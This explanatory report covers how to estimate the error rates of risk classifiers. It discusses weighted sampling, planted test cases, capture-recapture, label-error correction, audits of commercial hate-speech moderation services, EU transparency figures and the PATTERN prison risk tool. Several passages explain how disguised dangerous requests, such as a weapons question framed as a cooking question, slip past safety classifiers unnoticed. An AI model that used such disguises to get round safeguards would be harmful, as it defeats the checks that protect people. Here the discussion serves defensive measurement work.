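Reviewers will find more misses if more of the sample comes from requests that are likely to be misses, such as those that scored just below the threshold. This uneven sampling would distort the estimate, so the developer weights each label by the inverse of the request's chance of selection. For example, a request with a one in 1,000 chance of being selected counts as 1,000 requests.

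Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year to estimate what share of the views on its platform go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sample is drawn. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. Each item also gets a small minimum weight, so even the safest-looking items can be selected. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels. In three policy areas, using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as sampling by views alone.

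A developer can rely on the score too much when selecting items to sample. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Using the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but a few items were weighted so heavily that the effective sample size was only 8% of the nominal size. Using the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63% but the estimate stayed almost unbiased.

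The simulation's violation rate was 0.5%, 500 times the base rate in the running example. When danger is much rarer, sampling by score still finds misses but does little to lower the upper bound on their number. Suppose four of the five misses are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests. Reviewers who label all of these will find all four, whereas reviewers who label 100,000 random requests will probably find none. But about 9.9 million requests remain, and if reviewers label 10,000 of those and find no misses, there could still be about 2,970. If the 10,000 included the fifth miss, it would represent 990 requests, and the estimate would rise from 4 to 994.

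The low-scoring group can't be ignored, because it contains the most worrying misses. For example, a weapons question successfully disguised as a cooking question gets a low score. Weighting also requires every request to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the estimates can't cover traffic that the service never logged.

### Planting known cases

Dangerous requests are rare, but the developer can supply them. If testers send 300 through the live service and the classifier misses 15, the estimated false negative rate is 5%, with an exact interval of 2.8% to 8.1%. If it catches all 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%. Neither figure depends on the base rate, so testers need only a few hundred cases instead of the millions of labels otherwise required.

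However, the developer must assume that the planted requests resemble the ones real attackers send. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of requests like the planted ones, but half of all real attacks use a disguise that the testers didn't think of, and it misses 40% of those. The real false negative rate is then 22.5%, nearly three times the top of the interval. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling from the testers' collection, so adding more cases of the same kind would narrow it without bringing it closer to the real rate.

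Old failures make better test cases than invented ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two experiments on inspecting software requirements, in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document. People had made these defects while writing the documents or had found them later in development. A developer can likewise test a new classifier on dangerous requests that got past an earlier one, as long as the new one wasn't trained on them. This test set would still include only the misses that somebody noticed.

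*Constitutional Classifiers++* measures refusal rates on live traffic and misses on red-teamers' attacks. These are different populations, so putting both results into the flag-rate formula would not give a reliable base rate.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) describe a newer method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They measure how safety training changed the probabilities a model gives to its next words, use this change to make the model fail more often, count the failures and calculate back to the original rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, plus an unlabelled scan that took little compute, they estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Direct sampling could have needed hundreds of thousands of outputs.

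This method could help measure the last safeguard behind a classifier, the model's own training to refuse. It relies on the failure rate changing predictably between the altered model and the original. It can't be used to estimate how dangerous a service's users are, because a developer can't alter their behaviour as it can a model's.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and two detectors of dangerous requests can serve as the two catches. If the first finds *n*₁ dangerous requests, the second finds *n*₂ and both find the same *m*, Chapman's version of the estimate is

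*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

Suppose the classifier finds 95 dangerous requests, a separate investigation finds 60, and 57 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 96 × 61/58 − 1, or about 100 dangerous requests. The two lists together contain 98 different requests, so both methods missed about two, and the classifier missed about five.

Each list must contain only confirmed cases. If one list is complete and correct but the other contains raw flags, the simpler form of the estimate, *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*, equals the true number of cases divided by the second list's precision. At the running example's precision of 1.9%, the estimate would be more than 50 times the true number.

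The method also assumes that whether one detector finds a request doesn't affect the chance that the other finds it. Suppose there are 200 dangerous requests, and 100 use a disguise that prevents both detectors from finding them. One detector could still find 95 requests and the other 60, with 57 found by both, so the estimate would still be 100. Nothing in the data would show that both detectors had missed half of the dangerous requests.

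Theodoro (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which covers the related problem of counting AI agents' unlogged actions. In one test system, components that forwarded the logs failed and restarted, and the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which is too close to the 90% target to show that the method met it.

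In simulations, Theodoro then made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that one of the three records could not show. The interval contained the true value 65% of the time when these losses were a tenth more frequent, but only 19% of the time when they were a fifth more frequent, although it was barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that developers have to check the method's conditions by reviewing how the system works, because the estimate does not show when they fail.

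The most useful record in the test system was different in kind from the other two, which were activity logs. It showed the state of the system after the agents had finished. Without that record, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. By analogy, a second model that reads the same text as the classifier is probably a poor second detector. Reports from outside the company or investigations of suspicious accounts would be better, because they can uncover an attacker whose wording looked harmless.

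Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Answering exam questions differs from spotting dangerous requests, but the finding is a reason not to assume that risk classifiers make errors independently.

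*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for judging. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods that estimate errors by assuming independence fail when models share errors. If two detectors tend to miss the same cases, capture-recapture underestimates the number of misses, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

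### When the labels are wrong

So far the reference labels have been perfect, but real labellers make mistakes too. Suppose a model used as a labeller recognises a share *s* of the harmful items and wrongly marks a share *g* of the harmless ones. If a share *θ* of the items is harmful, the labeller will mark a share

*p* = *s* × *θ* + *g* × (1 − *θ*).

This is the flag-rate formula again, with the labeller in place of the classifier. Solving it for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

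*θ* = (*p* − *g*)/(*s* − *g*).

If a labeller marks 90% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones as harmful, and marks 5.45% of a sample as harmful, the corrected share of harmful items in the sample is (5.45 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 5%.

The developer estimates *s* and *g* from a calibration set, a collection of items that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to models that grade other models' answers, and calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. With *n* items in the sample, *m*₀ harmless calibration items and *m*₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

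[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *g*(1 − *g*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *g*)².

When harm is rare, *θ*² is tiny, so uncertainty about *g* matters far more than uncertainty about *s*. The developer should therefore use most of the calibration labels on harmless items, even though harmful ones seem more informative.

The correction becomes unreliable when harm is rarer than the labeller's false positives. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that 0.1% of views violate and a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items. About half of the labeller's positives are then mistakes. If it detects 90% of violations, the measured share will be 0.19%, nearly twice the true share. The formula corrects 0.19% to 0.1% only if the developer knows *g* precisely. Ten errors in 10,000 harmless calibration items give an interval for *g* of 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected share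 could be anywhere from less than 0.01% to about 0.16%.

The correction is useless for the unflagged traffic in the running example. The same labeller would mark about 10,000 harmless requests as dangerous, along with four or five that really are. The calibration set only shows that the number of harmless requests marked this way is between about 4,800 and 18,400. That range is too wide for subtraction to reveal the few real misses, and the corrected share will often be negative.

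Researchers usually replace a negative result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this for a judge that decides whether two comments are similar and has a false positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever the judge marks less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected share is zero. Such a zero means the method couldn't measure the rate, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that there was nothing to find. The 3.2% is itself uncertain because it comes from only 94 pairs, and its exact confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 9%.

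A labeller can also be too inaccurate for the correction to work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies how the correction depends on *s* − *g*, a measure of labeller quality known as Youden's J. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so if J falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the same amount of data gives nine times the variance. At J = 0, the labeller flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. The ordering agent's gate had J = 0 because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. It flagged nothing, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction could recover the true defect rate from that result.

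Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of items changes, provided that the labeller's errors depend only on whether an item is really harmful. A developer could then calibrate a labeller once and reuse the result. But Fiedler found that, on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one biology comparison, reusing a single calibration gave a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

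The same could happen to a developer who compares an old classifier with a retrained one, or calibrates a labeller on flagged requests and then uses it on unflagged ones. Flagged and unflagged requests contain very different text, so the labeller's error rates probably differ too. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their validation items from the same sample they want to correct. Fiedler also found that another method, PPI++, works better with weak labellers. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the model's labels on a larger sample. But it requires new human labels for each system, and when the harm is very rare, those labels will usually all be clean.

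Human labels also contain errors. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people judged whether AI agents had quietly replaced a faulty value, and agreed on only 24 of 42 cases. One found ten events that an automated detector had apparently missed. In eight of these, the agent had only repeated the same call, which the written definition excluded. Without those eight, the detector's estimated recall against that person's labels was 83%. A developer should settle such questions before calculating an interval, because when misses are this rare, one disputed label can change the estimate more than thousands of undisputed ones.

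For rare dangers, having experts check every item the model marks works better than correcting the total afterwards. If a model labels 3 million unflagged requests and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, experts have about 3,000 to read, which takes 100 hours instead of the 100,000 needed to read them all. Labeling that many requests is realistic, since Pinterest's system can label more than a million items a day.

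Expert checks remove the labeller's false positives but don't find the dangerous requests it misses. The developer therefore has to divide the upper bound by the share of the classifier's misses that the labeller recognises. If the labeller recognises 90% of them, a bound of 10 becomes about 11. If it tends to miss the same kinds of requests as the classifier and recognises only 20%, the bound becomes 50. The developer can estimate this share by mixing known classifier misses into the labeller's queue, since a labeller that does well on ordinary dangerous requests may do much worse on these.

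## Checking for uneven errors: audits of content moderation

Sampling and labeling give a developer average error rates for a whole service, but a good average can hide a group whose harmless messages the classifier flags constantly. In the first half of 2025, for example, automated tools removed 19.3 million pieces of content from Facebook in the European Union, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Spam made up 56% of these removals and hateful conduct 2%. If 30% of the hateful conduct removals had been mistakes, they would have lowered overall precision by only 0.7 percentage points.

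An outsider can look for such a group without access to the classifier's internals. In a black-box audit, the auditor collects texts with known labels, sends them to the service, records how it classifies them, and counts the errors for each group. Much of the evidence comes from hate-speech filters, because hateful texts usually have an identifiable target group.

### Dialect and paired tests

Early audits covered models that researchers could run themselves. According to Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues' *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Maarten Sap and colleagues' 2019 work on dialect bias showed that features of African American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech than features of what they called White-aligned English. A classifier trained on data with this pattern can learn to treat the dialect itself as evidence of hate.

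In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, which tests hate speech classifiers on one skill at a time. It pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that use similar wording, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used by the group it targets. A failed pair shows which distinction the classifier missed, which an overall accuracy score can't show.

The models HateCheck tested were biased against several groups, including women, immigrants and people with disabilities. Perspective API, a commercial service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, did better but had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, in which people quote or criticise hate to oppose it. HateCheck didn't cover dialects or implicit hate, which insults a group without using slurs or threats.

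### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues audited Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sending them about five million queries in 2024. A website that uses one of these services sends it a comment, gets back scores for categories such as "insult" or "hate", and decides how to act on them. For each service, the researchers chose the categories closest to each dataset's definition of hate and used the highest score among those categories.

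They used four datasets. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written implicit hate, and SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus) contains implicit hate written by people. Civil Comments has long comments with explicit hate, and HateXplain has short ones. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
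| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the texts are hateful, so accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of the two error rates. This holds for the other four services, but OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. If so, only Google caught more than half of the hateful texts, and it also flagged 39% of the harmless ones.

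Some of these errors come from the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, yet a randomly chosen hateful text had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability is called the AUC, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. Perspective ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more hate. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52%, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have helped much. Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective gave customers real guidance on choosing a threshold.

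The averages also hide large differences between groups. On ToxiGen, Google's false positive rate reached 99% for texts about Jewish or disabled people, compared with 39% overall. Google flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, even though half of the 400 were harmless.

For most other groups, the paper gives a "pinned" AUC, calculated on a sample drawn half from texts about the group and half from the whole dataset. On Civil Comments, three of the five services scored lowest on texts about LGBTQIA+ people: Amazon (85%), OpenAI (72%) and Perspective (86%). They scored 95%, 87% and 98% on texts about Latino people, but the dataset contains only 130 of those. Mixing in other texts also tends to make the differences between groups' scores look smaller than they are.

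### Changing one word

A group's error rate may be high because its texts are harder to classify, so the researchers also compared the scores of sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. They used 34 pairs of terms, such as "Muslim" and "Christian", to make about 25,700 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain.

Across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" had an average score of 0.42, and "Being Christian is fun" had an average of 0.36. The strongest bias was against LGBTQIA+ people, and it appeared in every service. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. A harmless sentence that scored 0.30 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay", enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

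Some swaps favoured the minority group. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than their counterparts, but these pairs replaced "latino" with "white man", which changes more than ethnicity. Another weakness is that 97% of the HateXplain sentences about Muslims were hateful, leaving only about 120 harmless ones.

The researchers then hid words in misclassified texts to see which had influenced the score. Words like "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless texts towards a flag, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful ones get through. Two researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by probable cause. The ranges below cover the five services:

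- **Neutral mentions of a group** accounted for 6–27% of false positives, slurs used without hate for 5–23%, counter-speech for 6–9%, reclaimed slurs for up to 10% and dialect for 1–7%.
- **Implicit hate** accounted for 19–28% of false negatives, and unfamiliar names for the target group for 8–15%.

These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service flags counter-speech. The two readers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They judged 2–13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 7–12% of the supposed false negatives to be harmless, and they were unsure about many others.

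All the texts were in English. The services may also have changed since the audit. OpenAI's model dated from March 2023 and Google's from August 2023, while the other companies gave no dates. The percentages describe how the services behaved in 2024 and shouldn't guide a purchase today. The services' reliance on group names is more likely to last, because HateCheck and other earlier audits had found similar problems and companies still hadn't fixed them.

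### Guard models on unfamiliar data

Perspective's results also show how a developer's own test data can mislead. On Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, Perspective's AUC was 97%, in line with the 97–99% that Jigsaw reports. On the other three datasets, it was between 70% and 83%.

Guard models, risk classifiers that developers can place in front of a language model, can fail far more badly on unfamiliar subjects. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several of them on legal topics. On one set of harmless prompts, the first Llama Guard flagged nothing, Llama Guard 2 flagged everything, and the more recent Llama Guard 4 still flagged 87.5%. The reported averages are consistent with a set of only 40 prompts, so a model that flagged none could still have a false positive rate of about 7% on similar prompts.

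A zero false positive rate can also mean that a classifier doesn't detect unsafe text at all. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual guard models, therefore highlights low false positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the unsafe texts. An auditor who compares groups needs the same rule, because otherwise a classifier that flags nothing in a language will appear to treat that language's speakers best.

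Misses in less common languages are a particular worry. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), which provides a hand-labelled Polish test, Llama Guard supports eight languages. Six of them are among the EU's 24 official languages, so a European service that relies on Llama Guard has no stated support for the other 18. WildGuard, another guard model, was built for English. The PolyGuard models (separate from the *Poly-Guard* dataset) cover 17 languages.

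*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested a version of the guard model ShieldGemma on prompts asking for misinformation. The model flagged 6% in English, 5% in Turkish, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. The main problem is that it let through 94% of the English prompts, and an audit that only compared languages would overlook this. Misinformation may be outside the rules the model learned, so an auditor should check what a classifier is supposed to catch before calling every miss an error.

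The AI judge that decides whether an answer was acceptable may work better in some languages than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes tests of two language models in ten languages, in which people checked an AI judge's verdicts and measured how often they disagreed with them. Without that check, an auditor could attribute errors in Thai to the classifier when the judge made them.

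### What platforms report in Europe

Social media companies must publish some error figures of their own. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template that lists accuracy, precision and recall.

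The first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. They look comparable, but a simple calculation shows that they are not. If accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R* all describe the same items, and a share *v* of those items breaks the rules, then misses make up *v*(1 − *R*) of all items and false positives make up *vR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together they are all the errors, 1 − *A*, so

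*v* = (1 − *A*)/(1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

The last column applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | less than 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
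| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145%, which is impossible |

TikTok probably measured its classifiers on items that the classifiers or users had already flagged, since it's unlikely that 96% of everything posted there breaks the rules. Facebook's figures fit something closer to all posts, so it could report 100% accuracy even though its systems missed almost half of the violations. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, though they could be separate averages over countries or classifiers. In April, its parent company, Snap, replaced the report with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), so anyone who quotes the figures should say which version they come from.

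The rules are partly to blame. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that neither the Act nor the template defines accuracy. The template calls for recall "for automatically removed content", although recall also depends on violations that the platform left up. A platform can satisfy the wording with a human-reviewed sample, appeal results or a description in words.

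Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. That figure matches the precision in the table, which lists accuracy as 91.8%. The later report also included comments for the first time, so the drop from 99.2% doesn't show that TikTok's moderation got worse.

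Some platforms have used appeals as a stand-in for errors. In an earlier report, X wrote that the number of appeals it received and how many succeeded represented its "possible rate of error". *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions by various platforms, which overturned about 30% of them. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the share fully or partly reversed at 39% in the second half of 2025. Neither figure is an error rate, because people who believe a removal was wrong are more likely to appeal.

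Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. The reversal rate is 30%, but the appeals show only that at least 0.6% of the removals were wrong. The platform could reduce both numbers by rejecting more appeals, without making its removals more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that successful appeals still give a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. In their example, a company promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 of a million removals on appeal. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were unjustified. The bound holds regardless of who appeals, but only reversals based on the original evidence and rules count toward it. The Act doesn't require platforms to set such a target in advance, so there is usually no promise to check.

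Appeals can also reveal changes worth investigating. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy noticed that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was blocking more posts that hadn't broken its rules, but Davy could not estimate how many without a reviewed sample.

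The breakdown by language could show whether some groups bear more of the errors, but it is incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither. A country's average can hide a high error rate in a minority language, just as a service-wide average can. Outsiders can't fill the gap from the EU's public database of moderation decisions because, as *Trading nuance for scale?* notes, platforms don't have to record the language of the content.

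### Auditing a tiering classifier

An audit of a classifier that sorts AI requests can use the methods developed for auditing hate speech classifiers. It also has to record what the service does after the classifier flags a request.

1. **Choose groups and wordings.** Include the languages and dialects that users write in, and the occupations whose honest work resembles misuse, such as nursing, toxicology and security testing. For each group, include harmless requests that use alarming words and dangerous ones that avoid them. Journalists and victims who quote a threat are the equivalent of counter-speech.
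2. **Write the prompts in pairs.** In one kind of pair, change only the dialect, language or group, so that the correct tier stays the same. In the other, keep the vocabulary but change what the person asks for, so that the correct tier changes. Fluent speakers should check each version, because a clumsy translation can change both the meaning and the tier.
3. **Agree on the correct tiers before testing.** Experts should assign them by the developer's written rules, and report any rule they consider unfair to a group separately from the classifier's mistakes.
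4. **Test the threshold in force.** Use the settings that real users get, and record the date, model, app or API, and type of account. A developer who can see the scores should also calculate the AUC for each group, to learn whether moving the threshold could help.
5. **Record the rule actually triggered.** Note whether the service answered, switched models, refused, delayed the reply or restricted the account. Start a new conversation for each prompt and send the prompts in random order, because an earlier flag may affect later requests. The developer should provide test accounts on which penalties don't build up.
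6. **Report both error rates for every group.** Give the number of prompts and a confidence interval with each rate. Precision belongs in the report too, although groups with different base rates usually can't have equal error rates and equal precision at once.
7. **Repeat the test after every update.** Run the same prompts on the old and new versions, and add new ones based on users' complaints. Keep some prompts secret so that the developer can't train the classifier on them.

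Testing requests in pairs makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose an auditor sends 200 harmless requests, each in standard English and in a dialect. The classifier treats both versions alike in 178 pairs, flags only the dialect version in 18 and only the standard version in four. The false positive rate is 7 percentage points higher for the dialect. If the dialect made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to four would occur only about once in 230 such audits.

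The auditor should then check which rule those 18 flags triggered. If the service penalises accounts that collect several flags, this gap could lead to a much larger gap in penalties.

BioTIER's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed that tests need to be repeated even when a model's name stays the same. An update can also lower the average error rate while raising the rate for one group. For example, if English accounts for 95% of a service's harmless requests, and English and the other languages start with the same false positive rate, a new version that halves the rate in English and triples it in the other languages still lowers the overall rate by more than a third.

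## Lessons from risk scores in criminal justice

Prisons and courts were sorting people into risk tiers long before AI services began sorting requests, and their errors are better documented. A tool scores a person on facts such as age and past convictions, and cut-points convert the score into a tier. The tier can determine whether the person waits for trial in jail or leaves prison early. An AI service follows the same steps, but criminal justice agencies often publish the points assigned to each fact, and researchers can check years later whether people were arrested again.

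### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 lets many US federal prisoners earn time credits by completing courses and work programmes. They get ten days of credit for every 30 days of participation, or 15 if they stay in one of the two lowest risk tiers. The tier also affects whether they can leave early for supervision in the community. Since January 2020 the Federal Bureau of Prisons has assigned these tiers with a tool called PATTERN. It rates each prisoner's risk of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, using different point values for men and women. The higher rating becomes the prisoner's tier: minimum, low, medium or high.

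A 28-year-old man with five criminal history points, a high-school diploma, an untreated drug problem, and no record of violence or misconduct would score 40 on the general scale in version 1.2 of the tool. He would get 28 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history, and lose 4 for the diploma. That puts him in the medium tier, which runs from 31 to 43. Completing four courses would take off 6 points and a residential drug programme another 6, which would bring him down to 28, in the low tier. Turning 30 would take off 7 points, more than the four courses.

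In 2020 two outside consultants checked how the developers had built the tool. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the published scoring sheets gave the wrong points for three items and the wrong cut-point between minimum and low risk for men. The model's data also had errors. For example, the developers had counted joining a course as completing it, and each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme. When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of its 60 weights changed.

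They then scored everyone in custody on November 28, 2020 with both the version in use and a provisional corrected version.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners scored | 122,891 | 7,778 | 130,669 |
| Changed tier | 13,410 (10.9%) | 760 (9.8%) | 14,170 (10.8%) |
| Crossed the line between low and medium | 5,130 (4.2%) | 348 (4.5%) | 5,478 (4.2%) |
| Of these, rated too high before | 2,793 | 100 | 2,893 |
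| Of these, rated too low before | 2,337 | 248 | 2,585 |

The public heard the largest count of misclassified people. WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release*, an NPR story from 2022, reported that about 14,000 people had been placed in the wrong risk categories. That matches the 14,170 who changed tier, but 61% of them stayed on the same side of the cutoff for early release. For example, a man who moved from high to medium would have earned credits at the same rate in both tiers.

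The errors to count are therefore the ones that change which rule applies, and these depend on the decision. During the pandemic the Bureau also used PATTERN to help choose prisoners for home confinement, and the attorney general's instructions gave priority to those in the minimum tier. For that decision, the relevant line was the one between the minimum and low tiers, which 2,452 men and 227 women crossed.

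An AI developer has the same problem when two tiers share a rule, as Fable 5's two strictest cyber categories did, because it may later give them different rules. If it has recorded only whether each request got the right rule, it will then have to measure everything again. Keeping a full table of correct tiers against assigned tiers would let it recount the errors in minutes.

A combined total would hide the fact that most of the men who crossed the line had been in too high a tier, while 71% of the women had been in too low a one. The corrections moved 2,080 women on the violent scale, more than a quarter of the women, but only 760 ended up in a different overall tier because the other scale often determined it. A developer who combines two classifiers should count errors in the final tier, because one classifier's error count can be much higher or lower than the final count.

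A third number, 1,745, comes from a footnote. The first edition of the review said the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. The revised edition said it would reassess only the 1,745 whose tier changed when the Bureau fixed just the mistakes on the scoring sheets. All three totals are correct, but each compares a different pair of versions or counts a different kind of change. None of them counts the people the tool misjudged, because the corrected version is also only a prediction. The practical damage was probably smaller than any of the totals suggests, since the pandemic had stopped most of the programmes that earn credits.

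### Mistakes made by hand

Staff errors moved more people between tiers than the faulty model did. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that more than 20% of prisoners had a different tier when a computer program calculated it from prison records than when Bureau staff worked it out on paper. Staff made mistakes most often on complicated items, such as counting misconduct reports and courses, but also on simple ones.

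To find the causes, the researchers had to ask regional offices for the paper forms, because staff had entered only the final tier into the computer, without the total or the points for each item. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, which removed this source of error. AI services score requests automatically, but they can repeat the record-keeping mistake. If a service logs only that it refused a request, nobody can tell later whether the cause was the score, the threshold or a fault in the code that connects them. Each log entry should also include the raw score and the versions of the classifier and the rules.

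### PATTERN's latest error rates

The Federal Bureau of Prisons adopted a corrected version of PATTERN, 1.3, in April 2022, with new cut-points that reduced the tool's racial impact. The law calls for a review every year, but in January 2026 the newest one listed on the Bureau's *AG Reports on FSA* page was from August 2024. That review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), follows 35,136 men and 5,157 women for three years after their release in fiscal year 2019. It treats a medium or high tier as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

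| Scale | Reoffended | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any offence | 46.8% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Men, violent offence | 18.9% | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Women, any offence | 31.4% | 61% | 11% | 64% |
| Women, violent offence | 5.5% | 18% | 7% | 76% |

PATTERN ranks people moderately well, with an AUC of 75–78%, depending on the scale. On the general reoffending scale, 10% of men in the minimum tier were arrested again or returned to prison, compared with 78% in the high tier. But two-thirds of the men placed in a higher tier on the violent scale had no new arrest for violence. Precision falls as the outcome becomes rarer, and the same problem affects classifiers that look for dangerous requests.

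The review also found that the general scales overestimate the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people with the same score. The 2021 review estimated this gap at 6 to 7% for Black women and found that the same scales underestimated Native Americans' risk by 12 to 15%. Correcting the coding errors did not create or eliminate these differences.

The reference label may be part of the problem. PATTERN counts a new arrest as reoffending, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the label contains that difference before anyone fits a model. The Bureau has started a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to use convictions instead. This might reduce the problem, but convictions still depend on who gets arrested and charged. Labels for AI risk classifiers can have the same weakness. If reviewers investigate some users' accounts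 more often, they will find more violations there, and a classifier trained on those findings will direct more attention to the same users.

### OxRec in Dutch probation

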